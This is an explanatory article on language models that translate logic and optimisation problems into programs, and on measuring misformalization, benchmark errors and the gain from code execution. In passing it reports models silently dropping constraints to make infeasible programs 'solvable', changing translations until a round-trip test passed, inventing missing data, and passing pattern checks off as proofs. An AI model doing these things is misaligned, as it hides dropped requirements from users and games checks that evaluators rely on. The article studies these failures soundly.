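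Newer models do better with this method. GPT-5.2 reached 93.9 per cent on AR-LSAT and Gemini 3 Flash reached 95.7 per cent. Kimi K2.5, an openly available model, scored 95.7 per cent when reasoning in prose and 95.4 per cent with Draft-and-Prune, so translating into code didn't help it. Ni and colleagues also found that eight of the 230 questions had wrong reference answers and one didn't match its text. A flawless system would therefore score about 96 per cent, so this test can no longer separate the best models.

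A wrong program can still pass the check if its error leaves a single wrong option. In the failure analysis, GPT-4o failed on 50 questions. For 24 of them the system had discarded every program, for 13 all the remaining programs were wrong, and for 13 the wrong programs outvoted the right ones. The method also uses about 125,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per question for 20 programs, compared with 40,000 for 20 prose chains.

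Most practical problems aren't guaranteed to have exactly one answer. A delivery firm may have many valid plans or none, so finding several solutions doesn't mean the program is wrong.

### Two meanings of "no solution"

Xie distinguishes the two possible causes of a "no solution" report because they need different responses. If the program is faulty, as in the trip through Madrid, Dublin and Tallinn, the language model should revise it. If the problem is impossible, for example because a firm's factories can't produce enough to fill its customers' orders, the system should tell the user.

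ORPilot treats both cases as errors and asks the model to revise the program. Xie's concern is that, for an impossible problem, this wastes time and ends in a failure that the system could have explained at once. A worse outcome is that the revision "succeeds". Suppose a customer orders 15 tables from the furniture workshop, so the program now contains these constraints:

```
constraint 4 * tables + 2 * chairs <= 96;    % wood
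constraint chairs >= 2 * tables;            % ratio
constraint tables >= 15;                    % order
```

Fifteen tables and 30 chairs need 120 units of wood, and the workshop has 96. The program is right and has no solution. If the system tells the model only to make the program solvable, it can do so by deleting any one of the three lines:

| Constraint deleted | Tables | Chairs | Profit | What is wrong with the plan |
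|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 24 | 48 | 2,160 | It needs 192 units of wood |
| Ratio | 24 | 0 | 1,200 | It has no chairs to go with the tables |
| Order | 12 | 24 | 1,080 | It is three tables short |

In each case the solver reports an optimum and the retries stop. The user sees a plan but may never learn that the system dropped a requirement to get it. Li and colleagues, who built the OptArgus reviewers, give another example in which the code leaves out the rule that carries stock from one period to the next. Goods can then appear in stock without being made or bought, and the plan looks unrealistically cheap.

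Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang (2026), in *OptiRepair*, tested this kind of repair on supply chains. They took programs that had a solution, added faults that left them without one, and had language models repair them. The models could relax or drop a constraint, and the first phase ended as soon as the solver found an optimum. About one in four of the repaired programs failed checks based on supply-chain theory, for example because orders swung far more than demand. A model might raise a capacity limit so far that one stage of the chain ordered ten times what it could physically handle. Since every original problem had a solution, the test doesn't show whether a model can recognise an impossible one.

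Some solvers can narrow a conflict to an irreducible infeasible subset, a group of constraints that contradict each other but become solvable if any one is removed. In the workshop example, the subset contains all three constraints. It doesn't show which constraint is wrong, or whether any is. A developer can compare each one with the problem's text. If all three match, the problem itself is contradictory, and deleting one would be a business decision rather than a correction.

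### Repairing, starting afresh or asking the user

Repair makes sense when someone has found a specific error and the rest of the program is sound. Fixing the reversed ratio in the workshop, for example, means changing one line. A general request to find and fix mistakes is riskier, because the model may also change correct programs.

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right*, measured both effects. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote optimisation programs and got 51.2 per cent of the answers right. A simple instruction to check each program, repair errors and keep what was correct then fixed 7.9 per cent of the wrong answers but spoiled 6.6 per cent of the right ones. For 1,000 problems, that would mean about 39 fixed and 34 spoiled, a net gain of five. At the same rates, the instruction would spoil more answers than it fixed for any model that was already right more than about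 54 per cent of the time. Xie reports that, in preliminary experiments, an agent that checked solutions caused more problems than it solved.

Wu and colleagues' system, OPT-Kraken, restricts what a repair can change. It lists the requirements in the text and checks that each appears in the mathematical model, that the text supports everything in the model, and that the code matches the model. It doesn't treat the solver's status, such as a report of no solution, as evidence of an error. If it finds a reversed inequality, it allows changes only to that inequality and the matching code. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it fixed 29.9 per cent of wrong answers and made none of the right ones wrong. These figures are based on the final answer, so damage to a constraint could go uncounted if it didn't change that answer.

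Starting afresh is better when the error affects the whole design, as with the factory that could deliver late. SemOPT starts again from the problem text whenever its first program scores too low. OPT-Kraken rebuilds a program from the text if it finds that local changes can't correct the error, and it doesn't show the model the old version. Of GPT-5.6 Sol's successful corrections, 48.5 per cent were local. For programs from two other systems, rebuilding accounted for 73 and 79 per cent of the successes, so the right choice depends partly on how the first program was produced.

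A new attempt may discard parts that were correct, and the model may misread the same sentence again. Drafting several plans gives the model a chance to find another reading. Repair can also leave the original misreading in place. This happened in round-trip checking, when a system changed the later translations until the test passed.

Neither method can supply information that the text lacks. If a sentence has two reasonable readings, or the requirements contradict each other, the system should ask the user. ORPilot does some of this before it writes any code, asking one question at a time and then summarising the objective, variables and constraints for the user to correct. In one trial, the summary included the assumptions that the factories began with stock and that costs changed from month to month. The user corrected both before ORPilot wrote the program.

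Asking questions takes the user's time, and the user can overlook a mistake in a long summary. Xie's tests on standard problem collections didn't include the interview, so they don't show how many errors it prevents. Questions are easier to answer when they describe a specific choice. The workshop's system could explain that 96 units of wood aren't enough for 15 tables and 30 chairs, then ask whether to buy 24 more units, make only 12 tables, or accept 15 tables with 18 chairs.

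## Measuring how often the translation is wrong

A test set with reference answers shows how many answers are wrong, but not how many programs misstate the problem. To estimate that number, a developer has to read some of the programs:

1. Run every program under the same time limit, and record crashes, timeouts and reports of no solution separately.
2. Calculate the return rate.
3. Calculate conditional accuracy.
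4. Draw one random sample from the wrong answers and another from the right ones, and compare each program with the problem text.
5. Record whether each program is faithful to the problem. If a faithful program's answer counted as wrong, record the cause, such as a faulty search, the output format or the reference answer.

It helps if the people reading the programs don't know which sample each one came from, because they may be too quick to approve a program whose answer matched.

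Suppose a test set has 500 problems. The system returns 440 answers, and 330 match the reference answers. The return rate is 88 per cent, conditional accuracy is 75 per cent and overall accuracy is 66 per cent. The developer reads 50 of the 110 wrong answers' programs and finds 30 misformalizations, then reads 50 of the 330 right answers' programs and finds 5. Scaled up, that gives

110 × 30/50 + 330 × 5/50 = 66 + 33 = 99

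misformalizations, or 22.5 per cent of the returned answers. Counting the wrong answers would have given 110, which is close only by luck. That count includes 44 faithful programs and misses 33 unfaithful ones.

### What overall accuracy hides

Two systems can have the same overall accuracy for different reasons. A system that answers 90 per cent of problems and gets 60 per cent of those right scores 54 per cent, as does one that answers 60 per cent and gets 90 per cent of those right. The first needs better translations, while the second mostly needs programs that run and finish in time.

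Overall accuracy is even harder to interpret when a system answers in prose after its program fails. Ni and colleagues list results for Logic-LM, an earlier system that translates logic questions for a solver. With GPT-4, it answered 19.6 per cent of the AR-LSAT law school admission questions correctly through translation alone and 43.0 per cent when it could fall back on reasoning in prose, so more than half of the correct answers in the second case came from the prose.

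Papers also differ in what they count as a returned answer. Ni and colleagues count a question as answered only if at least one program ran and, when their system discards programs, left exactly one option. Their rate of returned answers can therefore fall even when every program runs. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which tests ways of detecting wrong answers in mathematics, leaves out 1,682 of 63,876 outputs, including those the model did not finish, so its error rates describe only the rest. A developer measuring a whole system should count unfinished outputs as missing answers.

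### Wrong programs that pass

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ORGEval*, use a car maker to show how a wrong program can return the right answer. A sedan takes one hour of labour and an SUV takes two, and the firm wants as much revenue as possible. Suppose it has 80 hours and earns $20 from a sedan and $50 from an SUV. With *x* sedans and *y* SUVs, a right and a faulty program are:

```
maximise 20x + 50y  subject to  x + 2y <= 80                 # right
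maximise 20x + 50y  subject to  x + 2y <= 80,  x + y <= 40   # faulty
```

The faulty program adds a demand limit of 40 cars that the problem doesn't contain. An hour of labour earns $25 on an SUV and $20 on a sedan, so the correct program returns a plan to make 40 SUVs, which earns $2,000. That plan is within the added limit, so the faulty program returns it too.

The paper sets the revenue from a sedan at $30, but its example doesn't work at that price. The right program would then make 80 sedans for $2,400, and the two answers would differ. At $20, they differ only when the firm has more than 80 hours:

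| Hours of labour | Right program | Faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 SUVs, $1,500 | 30 SUVs, $1,500 |
| 80 | 40 SUVs, $2,000 | 40 SUVs, $2,000 |
| 82 | 41 SUVs, $2,050 | 40 SUVs, $2,000 |
| 200 | 100 SUVs, $5,000 | 40 SUVs, $2,000 |

Testing on one set of data can't distinguish the two programs unless the extra limit changes the answer for that data. Running both programs on several sets of data is a better test, but it requires a reference program as well as a reference answer.

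For some problems, comparing optimal values doesn't show whether a program is correct. If the task is only to find a set of sites that serves every customer within a budget, the objective can be a constant such as 0, and every program with a feasible solution then returns 0, even if its constraints are wrong. If the correct program has no solution, a wrong program with contradictory constraints also returns "infeasible".

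A program can return the reference value and still be wrong, and estimates of how often this happens vary widely. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *OptiMind*, trained a model to write optimisation programs and had experts read 30 of its programs that returned the reference value. All 30 were correct. In the tests of OptArgus, up to 31.1 per cent of the programs from some models that matched the reference value contained an error. The two studies used different models and problems, and Zhang and colleagues had first corrected their test sets.

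### Comparing programs as graphs

ORGEval compares the structure of two programs without solving either. It turns each program into a graph with a point for every variable and every constraint. A line joins each variable to every constraint that contains it, and is labeled with the variable's coefficient in that constraint. A variable's point records the variable's coefficient in the objective and whether it must be a whole number, while a constraint's point records the comparison sign and the number on the right-hand side.

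Not counting the rule that production can't be negative, the graph of the correct car program has three points and the graph of the faulty one has four, so the graphs differ no matter how many hours the firm has.

In larger programs, the software has to find out whether it can turn one graph into the other by renaming and reordering the points. No known method does this quickly for every graph. ORGEval uses a fast approximation, the Weisfeiler-Lehman test:

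1. Give each point a colour that depends on the information it carries.
2. Recolour each point according to its own colour, its neighbours' colours and the numbers on the lines between them.
3. Repeat until recolouring no longer splits any group of points with the same colour.
4. Compare the number of points of each colour in the two graphs.

If the numbers differ, so do the programs, but programs with the same numbers may also differ, because the test can't distinguish some symmetrical graphs. Wang and colleagues prove that this problem doesn't arise when both graphs are "symmetric decomposable". To check this condition, the software sets aside every point with a unique colour. The remaining points must split into groups that each contain every remaining colour exactly once, with no lines between groups. For example, a delivery firm's identical vans can form such groups, one per van, if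 the parcels all have different weights.

Every problem in Bench4Opt, the test set built for ORGEval, meets the condition, but the method covers only programs whose objective and constraints are linear. It also needs a reference program that can take the same data, and it rejects some valid programs. Adding a variable for unused capacity doesn't change the best plan, but ORGEval treats the result as a different program. By the same definition, it would reject the workshop's wood constraint if a model divided both sides by two and wrote `2 * tables + chairs <= 48`. A mismatch is therefore a reason to read the program, but it doesn't prove a misformalization.

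The method took an average of only 32 seconds on 25 problems that no solver had yet solved. For every pair of programs tested, it gave the same verdict on five random sets of data. Comparing optimal values on random data was much less dependable. For over 60 per cent of the programs, some of the data left no solution to compare, and about 6 per cent of the rest received conflicting verdicts. Consistent verdicts don't show that a method is accurate, though, since one that rejected every program would also be consistent.

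Wang and colleagues then tested eight language models on 394 problem descriptions. The two best, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4, matched the reference program 54.8 per cent of the time. Another 2.3 per cent of their programs failed to compile, so about 43 per cent compiled but differed in structure from the reference. Some of those may be valid reformulations, and newer models may do better.

### Right programs that fail

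A faithful program can fail a test because the scorer is too strict. Zhang and colleagues accept an optimal value *z* if it is close enough to the reference value *z\**:

|*z* − *z\**| / (|*z\**| + 1) < 0.000001

One of their examples shows how easily a right answer can miss this target. A company earns £30 per unit of product A and £10 per unit of product B. Each unit of A takes 6 hours and each unit of B takes 3, with 40 hours available per week. The company must make at least three times as much B as A. A unit of A needs four times as much storage as a unit of B, and "a maximum of four units of product A can be stored per week".

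The last sentence may limit only A, or it may describe a space that both products share. The text also doesn't specify whether the company can make part of a unit. Together, these doubts give four possible answers:

| Reading of the storage limit | Fractions allowed | Whole units only |
|---|---|---|
| A and B share the space | £146.67 | £140 |
| The limit applies only to A | £160 | £150 |

Zhang and colleagues changed the test set's reference answer from 146.667 to 160. The change comes from the storage limit, though they present it as a question of whole or fractional units. Both figures allow fractions. A program that returns 150 follows a reasonable reading of the text but is wrong under either reference answer.

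Even a program based on the original reading would have failed, because the reference answer was rounded to 146.667. The exact value, 146.666…, differs from that by about 2.3 millionths on the scale above, more than twice the tolerance.

A more lenient scorer has the opposite problem. *Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective* (2026) accepts a program if its optimum matches the reference with quantities either restricted to whole numbers or allowed to be fractions. This avoids penalising a reasonable reading, but it can accept a program whose solution calls for half a van.

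Formatting causes similar failures in mathematics. *ASyMOB* (2025) found a reference answer of "½, √*x*" where the solution was ½√*x*. The stray comma causes an automatic scorer to reject the right answer.

Other reference answers are wrong. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that many faulty answers in GSM8K treat percentage growth or depreciation as a fixed amount each year. If a car worth 10,000 loses 10 per cent of its value every year, it is worth 7,290 after three years. If the reference answer is 7,000, a program that correctly computes 7,290 is counted as wrong.

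### Audits of reference answers

Faults like these are common in optimisation test sets. Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs*, had 11 experts look for errors in seven sets, with at least three experts checking each error. Zhang and colleagues had a team of academics and doctoral students go through three sets four times in a month. The table gives the share of problems that each audit found faulty:

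| Test set | Problems | Xiao and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt | 289 | 26.4% | – |
| IndustryOR | 100 | 54.0% | 50% |
| Mamo EasyLP | 652 | 8.1% | – |
| Mamo ComplexLP | 211 | 23.7% | 51% |
| ReSocratic | 605 | 16.0% | – |
| NLP4LP | 269 | 21.7% | – |
| ComplexOR | 37 | 24.3% | – |
| OptMATH (linear problems) | 166 | – | 41% |

Xiao and colleagues give their figures as lower bounds. Having three experts check each reported error guards against false positives, but it doesn't find errors that everyone overlooked.

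A faulty problem doesn't always have a wrong reference answer. In Zhang and colleagues' audit, the reference answer was wrong for 25 per cent of problems in IndustryOR, 20 per cent in ComplexLP and 6 per cent in OptMATH. The main fault in OptMATH was missing data, which affected 29 per cent of its problems. One problem gave the cost of assigning an aircraft to two routes, followed by "and so on". Some OpenAI models invented plausible numbers for the missing data and continued solving.

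These faults greatly distort scores. GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available model, scored between 40 and 60 per cent on the original sets and between 70 and 90 per cent on the corrected ones. Part of that gain may come from better translation rather than fairer scoring, because the corrected problem texts are clearer.

One round of corrections may not catch every error. *Solver-Informed RL* (2025) describes the errors in several optimisation sets as minor and corrects them, but Zhang and colleagues later documented five remaining issues in its version of IndustryOR. Deleting faulty problems instead leaves fewer to test on. Xiao and colleagues did this, which probably explains why the version of IndustryOR that Zhou and colleagues used to test SemOPT had only 42 problems.

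Word-problem sets have fewer faults, but estimates for the same set still differ. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* found faults in 27 of 300 questions from GSM8K (9 per cent), of which 26 were poorly written and one had a wrong answer, though its introduction gives the figure as 5 per cent. It also found faults in 10 per cent of a sample from SVAMP, another set of grade-school problems. *KisMATH* gives a lower figure for GSM8K, 2 per cent, based on checking questions where a single model disagreed with the reference answer. The 9 per cent came from checking questions that any of several models got wrong.

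### Human readers and model judges

The two optimisation audits also show how much human readers can differ. They flagged such different numbers of problems in ComplexLP that they must disagree about at least a quarter of the set. Different standards may explain much of this. Zhang and colleagues flagged 20 per cent of the set because it was unclear whether quantities had to be whole numbers, a fault that Xiao and colleagues don't list among the main causes. The audits flagged similar numbers of problems in IndustryOR, but these could still be largely different problems.

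A written list of what counts as an error should reduce such differences, and so should labelling one line at a time, for which Al-Khalili and colleagues' annotators agreed 93 per cent of the time. A high percentage can mislead when most programs are right, however. If two readers each approve 90 per cent of programs at random, they will agree on 82 per cent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

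If two readers each approve 90 per cent of programs and agree on 91 per cent, their kappa is only 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Language models can read far more programs than people can, but they also miss errors. The judge in the formalization gaming experiments missed errors in 6 of 50 translations. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) tested models on students' incorrect solutions and found that the models were poor at locating the first error, even when they could see a correct solution.

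A judge's mistakes can also bias the estimated error rate. Suppose a judge flags 77 per cent of faulty programs and 15 per cent of faithful ones, roughly as OptArgus did with planted errors. If 10 per cent of programs are faulty, it will flag

0.10 × 77 + 0.90 × 15 = 21.2 per cent

and the developer will think the problem is twice as large as it is. Someone who knows both rates can work backwards: (21.2 − 15) / (77 − 15) = 10 per cent. To measure those rates, people have to label a sample of the system's own programs by hand.

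### What 50 or 100 programs can show

If a developer reads *n* programs and a share *p* is faulty, the Wilson formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96

For small samples, the intervals are wide:

| Share found faulty | 50 programs | 100 programs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0–7% | 0–4% |
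| 10% | 4–21% | 6–17% |
| 20% | 11–33% | 13–29% |
| 40% | 28–54% | 31–50% |

By the same formula, Zhang and colleagues' 30 correct programs out of 30 are compatible with a true error rate of up to 11 per cent. Comparisons between two systems are even less precise. If one has 10 faulty programs out of 100 and the other has 20, their error rates differ by 10 percentage points, give or take about 10.

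In the example with 500 problems, the estimate of 22.5 per cent has a margin of about 7 points either way. Most of that uncertainty comes from the programs with right answers. There are three times as many of them as programs with wrong answers, so each misformalization found among them stands for more programs. Reading 150 of them instead of 50 would cut the margin to about 5 points.

These calculations assume that the programs are independent. When one program handles many sets of data, as in the CP-SynC-XL tests, a single faulty line can produce dozens of wrong answers. The developer should then sample programs rather than answers, and use the number of different programs as *n*.

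## Calculating how much execution can gain

An interpreter takes over the model's calculation but not its reading of the problem, so the possible gain depends on how often each goes wrong. Four rates are enough for a rough estimate:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *s* | the chance that the model sets the problem up correctly in prose |
| *c* | the chance that it then calculates correctly |
| *t* | the chance that it translates the problem into a correct program |
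| *e* | the chance that a correct program runs and returns its answer |

If we ignore lucky answers, a prose chain needs a correct set-up and a correct calculation, while a program needs a correct translation and a successful run:

prose accuracy = *s* × *c*

program accuracy = *t* × *e*

Since *e* can't exceed 1, program accuracy can't exceed *t*. A system that translates 85 per cent of problems correctly will answer at most 85 per cent correctly, however good its interpreter is. Similarly, GPT-5.3-Codex's OR-Tools programs on CP-SynC-XL had a conditional accuracy of 89.3 per cent, and a faster solver could not have raised their overall accuracy much above that unless the programs that returned nothing were correct more often than the rest.

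If the model formulates problems equally well in prose and in code, then *s* = *t* and the gain from execution is *t* × (*e* − *c*). Execution then helps only if correct programs run more often than the model calculates correctly. The table assumes that the formulation is right 85 per cent of the time and that 98 per cent of correct programs run:

| Calculation right | Prose accuracy | Program accuracy | Gain in points |
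|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.0% | 83.3% | +15.3 |
| 90% | 76.5% | 83.3% | +6.8 |
| 98% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 0 |
| 99% | 84.2% | 83.3% | −0.9 |

In the last row, the model loses more answers to programs that don't run than it would have lost to bad arithmetic. The developer can avoid this loss by having the system answer in prose whenever a program doesn't run. If those problems are no harder than the others, accuracy becomes 0.833 + 0.02 × 0.842, or about 85.0 per cent.

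Translating a problem into code may also be harder or easier than setting it up in prose. Programs and prose are equally accurate when *t* = *s* × *c* / *e*. With *s* at 85 per cent, a model that calculates correctly 90 per cent of the time needs to translate 78.1 per cent of problems correctly for programs to match prose, about 7 points below *s*. A model that calculates correctly 99 per cent of the time needs to translate 85.9 per cent correctly.

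A developer can estimate the possible gain before writing any programs. If translation is no better than the prose set-up, execution can add at most *s* × (1 − *c*), the share of all prose answers with a correct set-up but a wrong calculation. In the example, this limit is 8.5 percentage points when *c* is 90 per cent and less than 1 point when *c* is 99 per cent.

### Adding correction

Suppose the system reviews every program, repairs a share *r* of the wrong ones and damages a share *d* of the right ones. The translation rate becomes

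*t*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *t*)*r*

Self-reflection corrected 21.4 per cent of the silent errors in SemOPT's tests. If it corrects errors at that rate and breaks 2 per cent of right programs, a translation rate of 85 per cent rises to 86.5 per cent. If 98 per cent of the programs run, accuracy is 84.8 per cent, slightly above the 84.2 per cent for prose with nearly perfect calculation. Reviewing the prose answers might raise the prose figure too.

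The benefit disappears if the review damages more than 3.8 per cent of correct programs. For a model that already translates 95 per cent of problems correctly, the limit is 1.1 per cent.

Repeating the review doesn't remove the limit. If *r* and *d* stayed the same in every round, the translation rate would approach *r* / (*r* + *d*), which is 91.5 per cent here. A model that started above that rate would get worse. In practice *r* will probably fall from round to round, since the model has already overlooked the remaining errors.

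### How errors compound

Small error rates add up over many conditions, as with the longer scheduling problems. If a language model translates each condition correctly 99 per cent of the time, and errors are independent, it gets all 20 conditions right in 82 per cent of programs (0.99²⁰). To get 95 per cent of programs right, it would need to translate each condition correctly 99.7 per cent of the time.

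Calculation errors compound in the same way, but an interpreter removes them. Suppose a problem has *n* conditions, each translated correctly with probability *p*, and needs *m* calculations, each right with probability *q* in prose. Then

prose accuracy = *pⁿ* × *qᵐ*

program accuracy = *pⁿ* × *e*

The next table uses *p* = 99 per cent, *q* = 99.9 per cent and *e* = 98 per cent:

| Conditions | Calculations | Prose accuracy | Program accuracy | Gain in points |
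|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 94.6% | 93.2% | −1.4 |
| 5 | 50 | 90.5% | 93.2% | +2.7 |
| 5 | 500 | 57.7% | 93.2% | +35.5 |
| 20 | 5 | 81.4% | 80.2% | −1.2 |
| 20 | 50 | 77.8% | 80.2% | +2.4 |
| 20 | 500 | 49.6% | 80.2% | +30.6 |

Even when a model's arithmetic is excellent, using an interpreter for a long calculation can raise its score a lot. Extra conditions in the problem lower the score with or without execution, and execution can't recover that loss.

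### Where independence fails

Translation errors often come in groups. A model that mistakes the travelling purchaser problem for the travelling salesman problem may get several constraints wrong at once. In the 20-condition example, 99 per cent of programs would be right if all the errors fell in the same 1 per cent of programs, and 80 per cent would be right if no two errors fell in the same program. The 82 per cent figure is therefore close to the worst case for that error rate.

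Formulation and calculation errors aren't independent, because problems that are hard to set up tend to be hard to calculate too. The formula for prose still holds exactly if the developer measures *c* only on problems that the model set up correctly, but taking *c* from a separate arithmetic test can be misleading. With *s* at 85 per cent and *c* at 90 per cent, prose accuracy would be 76.5 per cent if the errors were independent. If every calculation error fell on a problem that the model had also set up wrongly, prose accuracy would be 85 per cent and execution would gain nothing. The same caution applies to *e*, since long programs are more likely to contain a mistranslation and also more likely to run out of time.

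Lucky answers can push measured accuracy above *t*. If the model translates 15 per cent of problems wrongly and a fifth of those programs still lead to the right option in a multiple-choice test, they raise the score by up to 3 points.

The formulas also assume one program per answer. A model that runs code several times while it reasons may get an impossible intermediate result, such as 1000.5 works of art, and reread the problem. In that case the interpreter helps improve *t*. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* describes models that finish the derivation in prose and run code only to confirm the answer. The interpreter can help these models only if the check makes them change their answer.

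### Separating the code from its execution

Comparing prose reasoning with executed programs changes both the form of the reasoning and the way the answer is calculated. In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) added a condition in which the model wrote a program and then worked out the output itself instead of running it. They tested six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, three times on each of 1,113 problems. The problems came from 40 tasks, including arithmetic, graph problems and optimisation.

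| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reasoning in prose | 17.21% |
| Writing code and working through it in prose | 17.37% |
| Running the same code in Python | 48.84% |

Writing code by itself made almost no difference, so nearly all of the gain came from running it. This fits the assumption that *s* and *t* are about equal, at least for these tasks, but doesn't prove it.

Tong and colleagues also derive a formula for the gain from execution that allows for lucky answers. In words, it is

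(chance that the executed program is right × chance that the model then gets it wrong by hand) − (chance that the executed program fails × chance that the model is still right)

The published shares give a gain from execution of 33.08 − 1.61 = 31.47 points. When the executed program was right, the models working by hand got about 68 per cent of the answers wrong. When the program crashed or returned a wrong answer, they answered correctly about 3 per cent of the time. That figure may overstate how well they repaired faulty code, because a model can ignore its program and answer directly from the question.

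Execution nearly tripled accuracy, but 51 per cent of the answers were still wrong. That 51 per cent includes programs that failed to run and may include others that used a bad algorithm, so it isn't a misformalization rate.

### Early gains

In Program of Thoughts, Codex with worked examples in the prompt averaged 56.7 per cent across seven test sets when it reasoned in prose and 68.9 per cent when it wrote programs, a gain of about 12 points. The largest gains were 24.1 points on FinQA and 19.0 on ConvFinQA, two sets of questions about company finances. Chen and colleagues attribute these gains mainly to miscalculations with large numbers, often in the millions, when the model worked in prose. For FinQA they accepted prose answers within 0.1 per cent of the reference answer, so small rounding errors can't account for the gap.

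On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, programs helped most with equations, repeated calculations, symbolic algebra and counting arrangements. They made little difference to questions classed as plain arithmetic, probability or geometry.

Chen and colleagues later tested GPT-4 on four of the sets:

| Test set | Codex, prose → program | Gain | GPT-4, prose → program | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
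| GSM8K | 63.1% → 71.6% | +8.5 | 92.0% → 97.2% | +5.2 |
| SVAMP | 76.4% → 85.2% | +8.8 | 97.0% → 97.4% | +0.4 |
| FinQA | 40.4% → 64.5% | +24.1 | 58.2% → 74.0% | +15.8 |
| AQuA | 45.3% → 54.1% | +8.8 | 72.4% → 84.4% | +12.0 |

GPT-4, the stronger model, gained less from programs than Codex did on three datasets and more on AQuA. Its smaller gains are partly because it had little room left to improve. On GSM8K, GPT-4 gained fewer percentage points than Codex, but programs cut its error rate by 65 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for Codex.

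### When programs do worse

In the results for Parrot, GPT-4 did better with programs on two test sets and much worse on a third:

| Test set | Prose | Program | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.72% | 97.00% (from another paper) | +4.28 |
| SVAMP | 91.60% | 94.80% (from another paper) | +3.20 |
| MathQA | 83.17% | 66.29% | −16.88 |

Jin and colleagues took the program scores for GSM8K and SVAMP from other papers, so differences in the prompt or in the version of GPT-4 may explain part of those gains. The MathQA figures don't have this problem, and poor arithmetic can't explain the loss on MathQA because the interpreter did the arithmetic. GPT-4 must have set up problems less well in code than in prose, or many of its programs must have failed to run or returned answers in an unexpected form.

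Jin and colleagues got the opposite result with two small models they trained on MathQA. LLaMA2's accuracy rose from 22.62 per cent in prose to 46.04 per cent with programs, and CodeLLaMA's from 22.37 to 47.04 per cent. Both models calculated badly, so they had much more to gain from execution. They may also have learned conventions that GPT-4 hadn't, because they were trained on programs for this test set.

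These results also allow a rough check on the estimated gain. When it answered in prose, LLaMA2 got 77 per cent of the MathQA problems wrong, and calculation mistakes were the main fault in about half of those answers. If fixing the calculations had corrected all of these, accuracy would have risen by about 39 percentage points, but using programs raised it by only 23. Some of the miscalculated answers probably contained other errors, and translating the problems into code would have introduced new ones.

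### Gains on contest problems

Execution can no longer raise scores on school word problems by much. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026), a survey of how models handle numbers, reports that the best models score above 95 per cent on GSM8K, a set of such problems, so an interpreter could add at most 5 points. Faulty questions in the test reduce the possible gain further.

Harder contests leave more room. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compares two openly available models with and without tools at three levels of reasoning effort. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the results were:

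| Model | Reasoning effort | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Low | 50.4% | 72.9% | +22.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Medium | 80.0% | 91.6% | +11.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | High | 92.5% | 97.9% | +5.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Low | 37.1% | 57.5% | +20.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Medium | 72.1% | 90.4% | +18.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | High | 91.7% | 98.7% | +7.0 |

The gain shrinks as the model reasons for longer, as the formula predicts if longer reasoning prevents calculation mistakes. But longer reasoning may also improve the set-up, so the shrinking gain doesn't prove that calculation is the reason. OpenAI trained both models to browse the web as well as run Python, so some of the gain may come from browsing. The exam has only 30 problems a year, so a gain of 5.4 points is fewer than two problems.

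As with GPT-4 on GSM8K, a smaller gain in points can still remove a larger share of the errors. On the 2025 exam, tools cut gpt-oss-120b's error rate by 45 per cent at low effort and 72 per cent at high effort, but on the 2024 exam the reduction fell from 44 per cent at low effort to 19 per cent at high effort. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, neither model gained more than 2.7 points at any level of effort. *AgentMath* (2025) lists figures for OpenAI's o4-mini that are similar to the high-effort results on the 2025 exam, where its score rose from 92.7 to 99.5 per cent when it could use tools.

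Differences between models can matter more than their starting accuracy. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, selected competition problems for which Python is useful but not sufficient. They ran seven models on 1,000 of these problems, with and without a code interpreter:

| Model | Without interpreter | With interpreter | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% | 25.1% | +0.8 |
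| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% | 27.0% | +2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% | +12.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% | 28.7% | −1.3 |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% | +19.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% | 45.7% | +0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% | +4.4 |

o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash started at almost the same level, but one gained 19.3 points and the other gained almost nothing. The models could choose whether to run code, and their habits differed. Claude Opus 4 ran it on 99.8 per cent of problems and GPT-5 on 73.7 per cent. A model that rarely uses the interpreter can't gain much from it, but frequent use doesn't guarantee a large gain either.

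Access to an interpreter also changed the kinds of errors models made. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues had GPT-5 examine solutions that reached the right answer. Solutions produced with an interpreter contained fewer mistakes in arithmetic and algebra, but more faulty logic, unsupported assumptions and invalid strategies. The models sometimes tried many cases in code and took the pattern as proof, which can raise accuracy on a test that checks only the final answer. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 to treat code results only as hints, its accuracy fell from 27.0 to 25.1 per cent, almost back to its score without an interpreter.

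### Where long calculations keep the gain high

Execution still helped stronger models on problems that need many exact steps. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) generated new problems by computer so that models could not have memorised the answers. Its 44 tasks range from summing lists of numbers to solving Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs.

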